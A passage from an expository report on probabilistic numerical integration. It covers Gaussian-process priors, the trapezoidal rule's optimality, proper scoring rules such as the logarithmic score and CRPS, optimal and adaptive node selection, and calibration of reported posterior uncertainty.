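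The set of all functions with a continuous slope also has probability zero under Wiener measure. If we take 1,000 equal steps and add up the squares of the changes in the function, the total is almost always between 0.85 and 1.15 for a Brownian path, but about 0.0003 for Diaconis's integrand. As the steps get shorter, the total approaches 1 for almost every Brownian path but 0 for any function with a continuous slope. *Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021) describes a more general law behind such results. If a collection of functions is closed under addition and subtraction, as this set is, a Gaussian prior gives it probability zero or one.

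Smooth functions have probability zero under Wiener measure, so they contribute nothing to the average error that the trapezoidal rule minimizes. The rule's optimality therefore implies nothing about its error on any particular smooth function, or even on smooth functions as a group. With three nodes, Simpson's rule has a root-mean-square error of 0.167 under this prior, compared with 0.144 for the trapezoidal rule. But on Diaconis's integrand, which is smooth, Simpson's rule is more accurate, with an error of 0.002 instead of 0.0055.

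By December 2015, people disagreed about how much this matters. That month, the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the paper by Briol and colleagues in a blog post, *Probabilistic Integration*, and agreed with them that computational problems should be framed statistically. One reader liked the paper but was "not sold on the epistemic uncertainty argument", complaining that Briol and colleagues dropped that argument whenever the problem became complicated, by using a prior that did not represent their knowledge or keeping only its mean.

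The reader also objected to treating two assumptions as roughly the same: that the integrand belongs to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and that it is a draw from the Gaussian prior with the same covariance function. The reader noted that, for a function of $d$ variables, the draws have $d/2$ fewer derivatives than functions in the space. Kanagawa and colleagues give the same figure for the widely used Matérn family of covariance functions. The gap grows from half a derivative with one variable to five with ten.

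A later version of the paper, which does not mention the blog, addresses some of these points. In it, Briol and colleagues assume that the integrand lies in the space and call the mismatch with the prior "a technical detail". They note that a different covariance function,

$$\int_0^1k(s,u)\,k(u,t)\,du,$$

gives a prior whose draws do lie in the space, and they expect that a similar analysis would go through.

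That defence is reasonable for results about how fast the estimates converge, but not for the error bars. If we start from the Brownian covariance and make this change, the values 0, 0.3 and 0.2 give an estimate of 0.218 instead of 0.200. The standard deviation falls from 0.144 to 0.012, so an analyst who treats the choice between these priors as a technicality accepts a twelvefold difference in the reported uncertainty.

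The mismatch also makes it hard to interpret the prior as a belief. Briol and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates around the true integral if the integrand lies in the space. Someone who believed the prior would be certain that the integrand lies outside the space, and therefore that the theorem does not apply.

Kanagawa and colleagues consider the conflict less serious. They show that, under suitable conditions, the draws lie in a slightly larger space, so functions in the original space can approximate them well. When estimating a function from noisy data, the method based on the prior and the method based on the space can converge at the same optimal rate, even if the function is too rough to belong to the space. These results reconcile the two accounts of the estimate but leave open whether a user should read the 0.144 as a frequency, a belief or a bound.

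Briol and colleagues acknowledge that valid uncertainty depends on a well-specified prior, and that checking this for a given integral can be difficult. They also acknowledge in a footnote that a method which adapts its evaluation points may do better on a single fixed function than the worst-case theory suggests.

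## An estimate and a distribution are different outputs

For the function values 0, 0.3 and 0.2, Sul'din's approach gives the answer 0.200. The variance of 1/48 describes how well the trapezoidal rule does on average. Oates and Sullivan recount that Mike Larkin's 1972 paper, *Gaussian measure in Hilbert space and applications in numerical analysis*, proposed returning the whole posterior distribution of the integral, which here is $N(0.200,\,1/48)$.

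The numbers are the same as Sul'din's, but the distribution also gives probabilities that an estimate alone can't. With the three values above, the integral exceeds 0.3 with probability 24% and is negative with probability 8%. Larkin wrote that users could "evaluate confidence limits on the estimate of a required functional" (a functional is a number computed from a function, such as its integral). Today we would call those limits a credible interval. Larkin also called the prior a "relative likelihood", and Oates and Sullivan suspect that the dominance of non-Bayesian statistics at the time influenced his presentation.

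Larkin also wanted joint distributions of several unknown quantities. Under the posterior, $x(1/4)$ has variance 1/8 and its covariance with the integral is 1/32. If we then evaluate $x(1/4)$ and find it 0.1 above the chord, the estimate of the integral rises by $0.1\times(1/32)/(1/8)=0.025$.

The idea had little influence at first, partly because computers were too slow to make much use of it. Oates and Sullivan say that several papers on integration from 1991 onwards rediscovered Larkin's work to varying degrees.

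### Probabilistic and Bayesian methods

Oates and colleagues define a probabilistic numerical method as a map from the data $y$ to a probability distribution for the quantity of interest. An ordinary method is the special case that puts all the probability on one number. The definition doesn't specify how to produce the distribution. For example, a method can solve a differential equation many times, adding a small random disturbance at each step, and report the spread of the answers.

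The Bayesian kind has no such freedom. Cockayne and colleagues call a probabilistic numerical method Bayesian if its output is the posterior distribution of $Q(x)$. For any set $S$ of possible answers, the method must report the probability

$$\pi\big(\{x:\,Q(x)\in S\}\;\big|\;y\big),$$

except perhaps for data sets with total probability zero. Once the analyst has chosen the prior, the information and the quantity of interest, only one output qualifies. Cockayne and colleagues suggest "lossless" as an alternative name, because the output takes account of everything in the data.

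In the example with four functions, a Bayesian method must output "0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2" when the observed value is 0. A method that output a normal distribution with the same mean (0.2) and variance (0.16) would not be Bayesian. That distribution assigns a probability of 31% to negative integrals, although none of the four functions has a negative integral.

The definition constrains only the output, so a program can use any shortcut that gives the right distribution. Under the Brownian prior, for example, it can compute the mean and variance from the function values and spacings alone, without storing a distribution over functions. Oates and Sullivan estimated in 2019 that about half of the published papers on probabilistic numerics were at least approximately Bayesian.

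### When one computation feeds another

Distributions are most useful when the result of one approximate computation is the input to another. Cockayne and colleagues give the example of heart models, which couple several differential equations that a computer must solve approximately. In *Probabilistic Integration*, Briol and colleagues say that numerical error is often negligible but can accumulate through a chain of computations and seriously distort the final conclusions.

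Suppose the next computation uses the square of the integral. Squaring the estimate of 0.2 gives 0.04, but the posterior mean of the square is $0.2^2+1/48\approx0.061$. The best estimate of the integral therefore does not determine the best estimate of its square. Distributions can also show where to direct more effort. If the final answer is the sum of two independent integrals with posterior variances of 1/48 and 1/300, the first accounts for 86% of the variance.

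Combining distributions correctly requires some care. Cockayne and colleagues consider a user who splits an integral at 1/2, gives each half to a separate Bayesian method and adds the results as if their errors were independent. This works under the Brownian prior because the two halves of the integrand are independent given its value at 1/2. The integral over each half has a posterior variance of 1/96, and these add up to the correct variance of 1/48.

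With the smoother prior from earlier, an integrated Brownian path, the same procedure gives the wrong distribution.

| Prior | Halves computed separately and added | All values used together |
|---|---|---|
| Brownian motion | 0.200, standard deviation 0.144 | 0.200, standard deviation 0.144 |
| Integrated Brownian motion | 0.201, standard deviation 0.016 | 0.211, standard deviation 0.012 |

Under the smoother prior, the two halves are independent only if the slope at 1/2 is known. The value at the right end carries information about that slope, but the method for the left half does not use that value. Adding the variances also ignores the slope's effect on both errors.

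Cockayne and colleagues prove more generally that a chain of Bayesian methods gives a Bayesian result if the prior meets a condition they call coherence. This condition requires that, given the inputs to each method, the quantity it computes is independent of all earlier quantities the method does not receive. A user can check this before running anything. Oates and Sullivan say it is unclear how to combine methods that are not Bayesian, though they note that strictly Bayesian models can be fragile when the model is wrong.

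Oates and Sullivan accept that, where practical, a user can simply run a computation for longer until its error is negligible. They think probabilistic methods are mainly useful when making the error negligible would take more computation than quantifying it.

### Twice the minimum risk

Changing the Brownian prior's scale altered the posterior's spread but not the Bayes act. Even the Bayes act and its expected loss together do not determine the posterior distribution. Suppose a posterior gives probability one half to each of the values 0.056 and 0.344. Its mean is 0.2 and its variance is 1/48, the same as for the normal posterior given the three function values. Under squared error, the two posteriors therefore have the same Bayes act and the same expected loss. But the probability that the integral lies within 0.1 of the estimate is 51% under the normal posterior and zero under the two-point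 posterior.

The posterior mean is a Bayes rule for squared error. To check whether a method that returns the whole posterior is also a Bayes rule, we need a way to apply squared error to a distribution. Cockayne and colleagues treat the distribution as a randomised estimate. They draw a number $q$ from it, and the penalty is $(q-Q(x))^2$.

For a given data set, let $m$ and $v$ be the posterior mean and variance of the integral. Given the data, the draw $q$ is $m$ plus independent noise with mean zero and variance $v$. As before, such noise raises the mean squared error by its own variance, so

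$$E\big[(Q-q)^2\mid y\big]=E\big[(Q-m)^2\mid y\big]+E\big[(q-m)^2\mid y\big]=2v.$$

The posterior mean would have an expected penalty of $v$. Averaged over the data, the Bayesian method has exactly twice the minimum Bayes risk, so it is not a Bayes rule for squared error unless the data almost always determine the answer exactly. The argument does not require a normal posterior.

In the earlier example with one node at 2/3, the minimum risk was 1/27, so the doubled risk should be 2/27. We can check this without using the posterior variance. Before the analyst sees the data, $q$ and the integral have the same distribution, with variance 1/3. Their covariance is the variance of the posterior mean $\tfrac23v$, where $v$ now stands for the function value $x(2/3)$. This is $\tfrac49\times\tfrac23=\tfrac8{27}$, so the mean squared difference is

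$$\frac13+\frac13-2\times\frac8{27}=\frac2{27}.$$

The root-mean-square error rises from 0.19 to 0.27.

The factor of two is specific to squared error. In the example with four functions, drawing from the posterior raises the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.40, but it raises the mean absolute error only from 0.30 to 0.40.

Of course, a user who receives a posterior has no need to draw a number from it and act on that. The penalty is an odd way to judge a distribution, as becomes clear if we write it out. For any reported distribution $P$ with mean $m_P$ and variance $v_P$, the average penalty over the draws is

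$$(m_P-Q)^2+v_P.$$

This penalizes spread even when the spread accurately describes the uncertainty. An analyst minimizes the expected penalty by reporting the posterior mean with zero variance.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss the same formula, which statisticians had used to choose between predictive models. They too conclude that a forecaster judged this way does best by reporting a single number, however uncertain they are.

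### Scoring the whole distribution

Oates and colleagues suggest that the standard decision-theoretic approaches may be neither appropriate nor sufficient for quantifying uncertainty. The doubled risk seems to support them. But as they also point out, the analyst can make the action a probability distribution and, instead of squared error, choose a loss that rewards reporting that distribution honestly.

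A scoring rule is a loss of this kind. It assigns a penalty $S(P,q)$ to reporting the distribution $P$ when the true answer is $q$. The rule is proper if someone whose beliefs are given by $P$ can't lower their expected penalty by reporting anything else. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats them as penalties, as this report does.

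The logarithmic score is $-\log p(q)$, where $p$ is the density of the reported distribution. It is low when the report gave a high density to the true answer. Let $p_y$ be the posterior density of the integral. The extra expected penalty for reporting $p$ instead of $p_y$ is

$$-\int p_y(q)\log p(q)\,dq+\int p_y(q)\log p_y(q)\,dq=-\int p_y(q)\log\frac{p(q)}{p_y(q)}\,dq.$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from $p_y$. Since $\log u\le u-1$ for every positive $u$, it is at least

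$$-\int p_y(q)\left(\frac{p(q)}{p_y(q)}-1\right)dq\;\ge\;1-1=0,$$

where the last step uses the fact that neither density can integrate to more than 1. Equality requires $p=p_y$ almost everywhere. The Bayes act is therefore to report the posterior.

The earlier argument, which minimises expected loss separately for each data set, applies to any action and any loss. A method that returns the posterior for every data set is therefore a Bayes rule under the logarithmic score, provided the average penalty is finite. The Bayesian probabilistic method that had twice the minimum risk under squared error is optimal under this score.

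Oates and colleagues credit the result to José Bernardo, who studied how to design an experiment when scientists cannot say what its results would be worth to them (*Expected Information as Expected Utility*, 1979). One approach is to choose the experiment expected to provide the most information. Bernardo showed that this is a special case of maximising expected utility, given a suitable set of decisions and a reasonable constraint on the utility.

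The table below compares four penalties for the function values 0, 0.3 and 0.2. Each report is a normal distribution with the correct mean, 0.200, but its standard deviation may be wrong. The entries are expected penalties under the posterior, whose standard deviation is 0.144.

| Reported standard deviation | Squared error of the mean | Squared error of a draw | Logarithmic score | Continuous ranked probability score |
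|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.021 | 0.021 | infinite | 0.115 |
| 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.29 | 0.088 |
| 0.144 | 0.021 | 0.042 | −0.52 | 0.081 |
| 0.289 | 0.021 | 0.104 | −0.20 | 0.095 |

(The logarithmic score can be negative because a density can exceed 1.)

The squared error of the mean is the same in every row. It is a proper score, because reporting the true posterior is never worse than the alternatives, but it is not strictly proper. The squared error of a draw is lowest for the report with no uncertainty. The two scores on the right are lowest for the correct standard deviation.

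The continuous ranked probability score, which weather forecasters use, shows what was wrong with judging a random draw. It is

$$E|X-q|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the reported distribution. The first term is the average absolute error of a draw, and the second term gives an allowance for the spread. If we replace the absolute differences with squared ones, the allowance becomes exactly $v_P$ and cancels the charge for variance. This leaves $(m_P-q)^2$, the squared error of the mean, so the doubling disappears but the score no longer distinguishes between distributions with the same mean. With absolute differences the score depends on the whole distribution. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean absolute value.

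A score can look reasonable without being proper. Suppose we score a report by its density at the true answer, without taking the logarithm. For the same posterior, reporting it exactly gives an expected score of 1.95, while reporting a very narrow distribution centred on the mean gives almost 2.76, so omitting the logarithm is enough to reward overconfidence.

Researchers disagree about which proper score to use. Bernardo argued that a score should depend only on the probability a scientist gave to the immediate neighbourhood of the truth. Under regularity conditions, this requirement leads to the logarithmic score, up to a scale factor and a term that does not depend on the report. Gneiting and Raftery find the premise debatable. Weather forecasters have often wanted to give some credit for putting probability on values close to the truth, as the continuous ranked probability score does.

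The logarithmic score also needs a density, which can be a problem if the quantity of interest is the whole function. Oates and colleagues state their version for $x$ itself, using densities relative to the prior, and assume for simplicity that these exist. But with exact data under a prior such as Wiener measure, the posterior gives probability one to a set of functions that had prior probability zero, so it has no such density. The integral does not have this problem, because its posterior is an ordinary normal distribution. The continuous ranked probability score does not need a density.

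The first gap between optimal estimates and reported uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of actions and loss, not from decision theory itself. The optimal output is a single number if the analyst asks for the best number, but it is the full posterior if the analyst asks for the best distribution under a strictly proper score.

However, the expected score is still an average over the assumed prior. For example, the Brownian prior with scale $\sigma=0.1$ gives the integral a standard deviation of 0.014. An analyst who reports the posterior under this prior expects a logarithmic score of −2.82, which is better than the −0.52 that an analyst with $\sigma=1$ expects. If the function comes from the prior with $\sigma=1$, the first analyst's expected score is 46.7. Both analysts used a Bayes rule for their own prior. A strictly proper score gives each of them a reason to report their posterior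 honestly, but the calibration of that posterior depends on the prior.

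## Choosing where to evaluate the function

Most of the comparisons so far took the nodes as given, but when only a few evaluations are possible, the nodes must also be chosen well. Average-case-optimal information is the set of nodes whose best method has the smallest average error. Kadane and Wasilkowski matched this to an optimal experiment in Bayesian statistics. If $e$ is a candidate set of nodes and $d_e^*$ is its Bayes rule, the optimal set minimises $\mathrm{BR}(e,d_e^*)$.

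For an integral under a Gaussian prior and squared error, this Bayes risk is the posterior variance $r-c^\top K^{-1}c$. The formula contains no function values, so an analyst can find the best nodes before evaluating the function. Rescaling the prior covariance does not change which nodes are best, because it multiplies the posterior variance for every set of nodes by the same factor.

### The best nodes under a Brownian prior

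Suppose that both endpoints must be nodes. The trapezoidal variance is then $\frac1{12}\sum h_i^3$, where the $n$ spacings add up to 1. The cube is a convex function of positive numbers, so the average of the cubes is at least the cube of the average, and

$$\sum_{i=1}^n h_i^3\;\ge\; n\left(\frac1n\right)^3=\frac1{n^2}.$$

Equality holds only when all the spacings are equal, so the best nodes are $t_i=i/n$. Oates and colleagues credit this result to Sul'din. With three nodes, moving the middle one from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the variance from 0.021 to 0.031.

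An endpoint is a poor place to spend an evaluation, though, because it has an interval on only one side. Suppose instead that we know $x(0)=0$ and may put $n$ nodes anywhere. The same convexity argument makes the spacings up to the last node equal. If each is $h$ and the gap after the last node is $h_{\rm end}$, the variance is

$$\frac{nh^3}{12}+\frac{h_{\rm end}^3}{3}.$$

Lengthening the last gap by a small amount $\delta$ shortens each of the other spacings by $\delta/n$, and changes the variance by $(h_{\rm end}^2-h^2/4)\,\delta$. At the optimum this is zero, so the last gap is half a spacing. Since $nh+h_{\rm end}=1$, we get

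$$h=\frac{2}{2n+1},\qquad t_i=\frac{2i}{2n+1},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(Q\mid y)=\frac{1}{3(2n+1)^2}.$$

For $n=1$ these are the node at 2/3 and the variance of 1/27 from the earlier example. The estimate gives every function value the same weight, $2/(2n+1)$.

If the starting value is almost completely unknown, the function is not fixed at either end. The best design then places the first and last nodes half a spacing from the ends. These are the nodes of the midpoint rule, and the variance is $1/(12n^2)$. The results for three evaluations are as follows.

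| Assumptions | Best three nodes | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown starting value, nodes required at both ends | 0, 1/2, 1 | 0.144 |
| Unknown starting value, nodes anywhere | 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 | 0.096 |
| $x(0)=0$, nodes anywhere | 2/7, 4/7, 6/7 | 0.082 |

So the trapezoidal rule makes the best use of its three function values, but choosing other points can cut the standard deviation by a third.

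The best nodes also depend on the quantity of interest and on the prior. With $x(0)=0$ and one evaluation, the best node is 2/3 for estimating the integral and 3/4 for reconstructing the whole function. Evaluating at 3/4 reduces the mean squared error of the reconstruction from 0.5 to 0.125, compared with 0.095 for the ideal measurement, a weighted integral. Under an integrated Brownian motion prior, the best single node for the integral is about 0.71, and using it instead of 2/3 lowers the posterior standard deviation from 0.021 to 0.019.

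When the quantity of interest has several components, the best design can depend on the loss. Under squared error, the best design has the smallest sum of posterior variances, which statisticians call A-optimality. Under 0–1 loss with a very small tolerance and a normal posterior, the best design has the smallest determinant of the posterior covariance matrix, which is D-optimality. Suppose one design leaves two independent components with variances 1 and 9, and another leaves both with variance 4. The first design has the larger sum (10 against 8) but the smaller determinant (9 against 16), so it is better under the 0–1 loss and worse under squared error. For a single integral with a normal posterior, both criteria reduce to minimising the variance.

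### Choosing the nodes one at a time

Many integration programs choose nodes adaptively, meaning that the position of the next node depends on the function values already computed. For example, a program might evaluate the function more often where it seems to be changing quickly. Statisticians would call this a sequential experiment.

Adaptive choice has no advantage in most of the examples so far. Wasilkowski and Woźniakowski (1984) proved this in *Can Adaption Help on the Average?* for linear problems, in which both the data and the quantity of interest are linear in $x$, under a family of priors that includes Gaussian priors.

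For a Gaussian prior and a fixed number of evaluations $n$, the proof is short. Let $T$ be the set of nodes that an adaptive method ends up using. Each time the method picks a node, it has already seen the earlier values, so the next position is simply a number and the usual conditioning formula applies. The final posterior is therefore the same as if the analyst had fixed the nodes $T$ in advance and observed the same values. Plaskota, in *Noisy Information and Computational Complexity*, proves this step in general. The posterior variance $V(T)$ depends on the nodes but not otherwise on the values. If $V_n^*$ is the smallest variance that any $n$ nodes can give, then $V(T)\ge V_n^*$ for every data set, and so

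$$E[V(T)]\ge V_n^*.$$

A fixed set of nodes attains this bound, so no adaptive method can beat it.

For example, with $x(0)=0$ and two evaluations, the best nodes are 2/5 and 4/5. If the first evaluation returns 5, which is about eight prior standard deviations from zero, the best second node is still 4/5. A practical analyst would suspect that the function varies more than expected, but the Brownian prior has a fixed covariance, so no observed value can change the roughness it implies elsewhere.

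Adaptivity also does not help when the overall scale $\sigma$ is unknown. For a given $\sigma$, the posterior variance is $\sigma^2V(T)\ge\sigma^2V_n^*$, and averaging over $\sigma$ preserves the inequality. An adaptive method for integration needs a prior under which the function values can provide evidence that some regions are harder than others.

The worst-case result is similar. Suppose every evaluation of a Lipschitz function returns zero. An adaptive method then follows one sequence of nodes, and the sawtooth function that is zero at those nodes and its negative both fit the data. The method therefore cannot guarantee a smaller error than a method that fixes the same nodes in advance.

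Fixed nodes also allow parallel evaluation. Wasilkowski and Woźniakowski point out that $n$ processors can make all $n$ evaluations in the time of one, while an adaptive method must wait for each result. Kadane and Wasilkowski thought the theorem significant because practitioners used adaptive methods so widely. They also applied it to their factor-analysis problem, where the least favourable distribution is Gaussian, so the best fixed measurements are also the best among all sequential designs.

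### When adaptive choice helps

The proof relies on the Gaussian prior even when the problem is linear. Suppose $x(t)$ is 0 up to an unknown point $\theta$ and 1 after it, where $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The integral is $1-\theta$. This random step function has mean $t$ and covariance $\min(s,t)-st$, the same mean and covariance as a Brownian path conditioned on $x(0)=0$ and $x(1)=1$.

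With fixed nodes, the step falls in a gap of length $h_i$ with probability $h_i$, and the remaining variance is then $h_i^2/12$. The average variance is therefore $\frac1{12}\sum h_i^3$, the same as for the Brownian path. Ten equally spaced nodes inside the interval give a standard deviation of 0.026 under both priors. An adaptive method can do better on the step function, because each value shows which side of the node the step is on. The method can therefore halve the remaining interval with each evaluation, which brings the standard deviation down to 0.0003 after ten. Under the Gaussian prior with the same mean and covariance, no adaptive method can improve on 0.026 with ten evaluations.

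Novak observes in *On the power of adaption* that a seemingly small change in the assumptions can lead to a different answer. Wasilkowski and Gao (1992) studied a richer version of the step example in *On the power of adaptive information for functions with singularities*, using a Wiener-like distribution on functions that have singular points. An adaptive algorithm can locate such a point accurately with a small probability of failure. They show that an integration method that does this is better, in a probabilistic sense, than nonadaptive methods.

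Adaptive choice can also help when the quantity of interest is nonlinear. Finding a root, for example, is much like finding the step. For a function that changes sign between 0 and 1, Wasilkowski and Woźniakowski give the best guaranteed error after $n$ evaluations as $1/(2(n+1))$ for fixed nodes and $2^{-(n+1)}$ for repeated halving. With ten evaluations, these are 0.045 and 0.0005.

For the minimum of a function, adaptive choice helps even under Wiener measure. If a Brownian path has values $a$ and $b$ at neighbouring nodes a distance $h$ apart, and $m$ is the lowest value seen so far, the probability that the path falls below $m$ between them is

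$$\exp\left\{-\frac{2(a-m)(b-m)}{h}\right\}.$$

With $h=0.1$, this probability is 82% if both values are 0.1 above $m$, but about two in a billion if both are 1 above it. The observed values therefore show where further evaluations could be useful. *Average performance of a class of adaptive algorithms for global optimization* (1997) constructs, for any $\delta>0$, an adaptive algorithm whose error shrinks like $n^{-(1-\delta)}$. Previously studied nonadaptive methods achieved only $n^{-1/2}$.

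Noise can also affect whether adaption helps. If the noise is normal, the posterior variance still does not depend on the observed values, so the proof still holds. Kadane, Wasilkowski and Woźniakowski (1988), in *On adaption with noisy information*, considered other kinds of noise, and Plaskota describes one of their examples. Two unknown numbers have independent standard normal priors, and each reading of either number has an error of exactly $+1$ or $-1$, with equal probability. When two readings of the same number differ, their average is exactly that number. An adaptive analyst can read the first number until this happens, then use the remaining readings on the second.

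With 20 readings, a fixed schedule that allots ten to each number has a root-mean-square error of 0.042 for the pair. The adaptive schedule has an error of 0.006, and the ratio of the fixed schedule's error to the adaptive schedule's grows without limit as the number of readings increases.

A variable number of evaluations makes less difference in linear Gaussian problems. If a method makes $N$ evaluations, where $N$ may depend on the observed values, its average variance is at least $E[V_N^*]$ by the earlier proof. For the Brownian prior with $x(0)=0$, the minimum variance $1/(3(2n+1)^2)$ is convex in $n$, so varying the number can at best interpolate linearly between the minimum variances at neighbouring whole numbers. For the earlier target of a root-mean-square error of 0.1, this could at best reduce the number of evaluations needed from three to an average of 2.51. *On adaptive information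 with varying cardinality for linear problems* (1989) extends the negative result for adaptive information with a variable number of evaluations from Gaussian priors to a wider class.

### The best nodes for reporting a distribution

All of these designs minimise the error of an estimate. Oates and colleagues ask whether the same nodes are best for a method that returns the whole posterior. They want the posterior to be concentrated near the true answer and calibrated, and they want good nodes to be practical to find. The first two aims conflict because the most concentrated posterior puts all its probability on one number, but a calibrated posterior must be spread widely enough to cover the truth.

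The criterion they study is the expected loss between the truth and a random draw $q$ from the posterior:

$$C(e)=E\,\ell(Q(x),q).$$

Under squared error, this is the doubled risk derived earlier, so for any prior

$$C(e)=2\,\mathrm{BR}(e,d_e^*)$$

for every set of nodes, so the two criteria have the same optimum. For the trapezoidal rule, $C(e)$ is $\frac16\sum h_i^3$, and equal spacing is again best.

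Oates and colleagues favour the criterion partly because it is easy to compute. A program can draw pairs from the posterior and average the loss between the two members of each pair, without searching for a Bayes act. They demonstrate the criterion on Poisson's equation, a standard partial differential equation, by choosing nine points in a square one after another. The chosen points spread out to fill the square when the difference between two solutions was measured by a root mean square, but not when it was measured by the largest difference anywhere in the square.

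Minimising the Bayes risk must give the same design in the second case, because the problem is linear and its prior is Gaussian, although they say it is unclear whether the design would be similar. The difference between two independent draws from a Gaussian posterior has the same distribution as $\sqrt2$ times the difference between one draw and the mean. The posterior mean is a Bayes act for any norm of the error, by the earlier symmetry argument. Therefore $C(e)=\sqrt2\,\mathrm{BR}(e,d_e^*)$ for every design and norm.

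### Where the two criteria disagree

With other posteriors, the best experiment for an estimate can differ from the best one under $C$. Oates and colleagues try to prove this with the 0–1 loss, but the counterexample in their 2019 preprint contains an error. The task in the counterexample is to decide whether $x$ belongs to a group with prior probability $\pi_1$. They assign a Bayes risk of $\pi_1$ to an experiment that reveals the answer, but the correct value is zero. With that value, both criteria choose this experiment.

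They do differ in another example. Suppose we want to know whether an integral exceeds some threshold, and the prior probability that it does is 0.2. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the posterior probability of "yes" is $p$, the best answer is wrong with probability $\min(p,1-p)$, while an answer drawn at random from the posterior is wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$.

Experiment A gives $p=0$ in 60% of cases and $p=0.5$ in the other 40%. Experiment B gives $p=0.179$ in 95% of cases and $p=0.6$ in the other 5%. Both sets of posterior probabilities average to 0.2, as they must.

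| Experiment | Bayes risk | Criterion $C$ | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.48 |

A user who must answer yes or no should choose B, because it occasionally raises the probability above one half and so changes the best answer from "no" to "yes". Experiment A is useless to them, because "no" is at least as good an answer as "yes" whatever its result. But A settles the question in 60% of cases, so it is much better than B under $C$.

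A ranks higher under the criterion because, for a yes-or-no quantity coded as 1 or 0, the 0–1 loss between the truth and a draw equals their squared difference. $C$ is therefore twice the Bayes risk of reporting a probability under squared-error loss. A also ranks higher under the logarithmic score, another measure of the quality of reported probabilities. The best experiment depends on whether the user needs a decision or a probability.

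Neither answer calibrates the reported probabilities. Oates and colleagues say that $C$ is not designed to ensure calibration, which depends mainly on the choice of prior. The two analysts compared earlier used Brownian priors with scales $\sigma=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, under which $C$ is 0.0004 and 0.042 respectively. The first analyst therefore gets the better value whichever function the two are integrating.

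## What it means for reported uncertainty to be calibrated

A 95% interval is calibrated if it contains the true answer 95% of the time over a stated population of problems. A reported distribution also gives many other probabilities, and *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* (Cockayne, Graham and colleagues, 2022) defines calibration for all of them. The definition applies to any procedure, Bayesian or not, that turns data into a probability distribution.

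For data $y$, let $F_y(q)$ be the reported probability that the integral is at most $q$. Now draw a function $x$ from the prior $\pi$, compute its data $y(x)$, run the method and evaluate

$$U=F_{y(x)}\big(Q(x)\big).$$

$U$ is the position of the true integral within the reported distribution. It is 0.5 if the integral falls at the reported median, and 0.99 if it falls far out in the upper tail. The method is strongly calibrated if $U$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over repeated draws of $x$. The interval from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile contains the integral when $U$ lies between 0.025 and 0.975, so under strong calibration it contains the integral 95% of the time. Intervals between other percentiles also contain the integral as often as they should.

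When the data are noisy, the analyst must also draw the noise. If the unknown has several components, the full definition requires $U$ to be uniform for every suitable scalar function of those components.

### Exact posteriors are calibrated under their own prior

Suppose that the method reports the exact posterior, and that $F_y$ is continuous and strictly increasing. Given the data, the integral then has distribution function $F_y$, so for any $u$ between 0 and 1,

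$$P(U\le u\mid y)=P\big(Q(x)\le F_y^{-1}(u)\;\big|\;y\big)=F_y\big(F_y^{-1}(u)\big)=u.$$

$U$ is therefore uniform for each data set, and so also on average over data sets. Cockayne and colleagues trace this argument to a 2006 paper by Cook, Gelman and Rubin, who used it to check software for Bayesian inference.

The proof uses the prior both to generate the functions and to compute the posterior, so it fails if the two priors differ. The analyst who used a Brownian prior with scale $\sigma=0.1$ when the functions came from the prior with $\sigma=1$ gets the same estimates as under the right prior, but reports a standard deviation that is ten times too small. The 95% intervals then contain the integral only 16% of the time.

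### Accuracy and calibration are separate properties

The example with one node at 2/3 shows that accuracy and calibration do not always occur together. The observed value is $v=x(2/3)$, the prior for the integral is $N(0,1/3)$, and the posterior is $N(\tfrac23v,\,1/27)$. The table compares several distributions that a method could report for functions drawn from the Brownian prior.

| Output | Mean squared error of its mean | 95% interval | Coverage | Expected logarithmic score |
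|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior | 1/27 | $\tfrac23v\pm0.38$ | 95% | −0.23 |
| Unchanged prior | 1/3 | $0\pm1.13$ | 95% | 0.87 |
| Point mass on the posterior mean | 1/27 | $\tfrac23v\pm0$ | 0% | infinite |
| Posterior with half the standard deviation | 1/27 | $\tfrac23v\pm0.19$ | 67% | 0.58 |
| Posterior with twice the standard deviation | 1/27 | $\tfrac23v\pm0.75$ | over 99.9% | 0.09 |

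The unchanged prior is strongly calibrated because the integral has that distribution over the population. But its mean squared error is nine times the minimum because it doesn't use the data. Cockayne and colleagues use this example to argue that calibration alone does not justify using a method. A posterior based on only part of the data is also calibrated, by the same proof.

The other incorrect outputs all have the optimal estimate, whose error is normal with standard deviation $s=0.19$. If an analyst reports a standard deviation of $s/2$, the 95% interval extends $1.96\times s/2=0.98s$ on either side of the estimate and contains the true value 67% of the time. Reporting $2s$ widens the interval to $3.92s$ on either side, so it almost never misses the true value.

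The correct posterior has the lowest logarithmic score, as it must under a strictly proper score. But both outputs with the wrong standard deviation score better than the unchanged prior, even though the prior is calibrated and they are not. A strictly proper score depends on how informative a distribution is as well as how calibrated it is, so a better score does not show that a method is better calibrated.

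### Weak calibration

Strong calibration assumes that the reported distribution has a density that is positive everywhere. Without such a density, even an exact posterior can fail to be strongly calibrated. In the example with four functions, after observing a value of 0, the integral was 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. $U$ can then equal only 0.8 or 1, so it can't be uniform.

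Cockayne and colleagues therefore define a weaker property. Suppose we draw $x$ from the prior, compute its data, run the method, and draw a number $q$ from the reported distribution. The method is weakly calibrated if, over many repetitions, $q$ has the same distribution as the integral under the prior. The exact posterior in the four-function example is weakly calibrated, because $q$ is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which match the prior.

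Strong calibration implies weak calibration under mild conditions, but the reverse is false. Cockayne and colleagues illustrate this with "mirror Bayes", a method that reverses the sign of the data before computing the posterior. In the one-node example it reports $N(-\tfrac23v,\,1/27)$. The draws have mean zero and variance

$$\frac49\times\frac23+\frac1{27}=\frac13,$$

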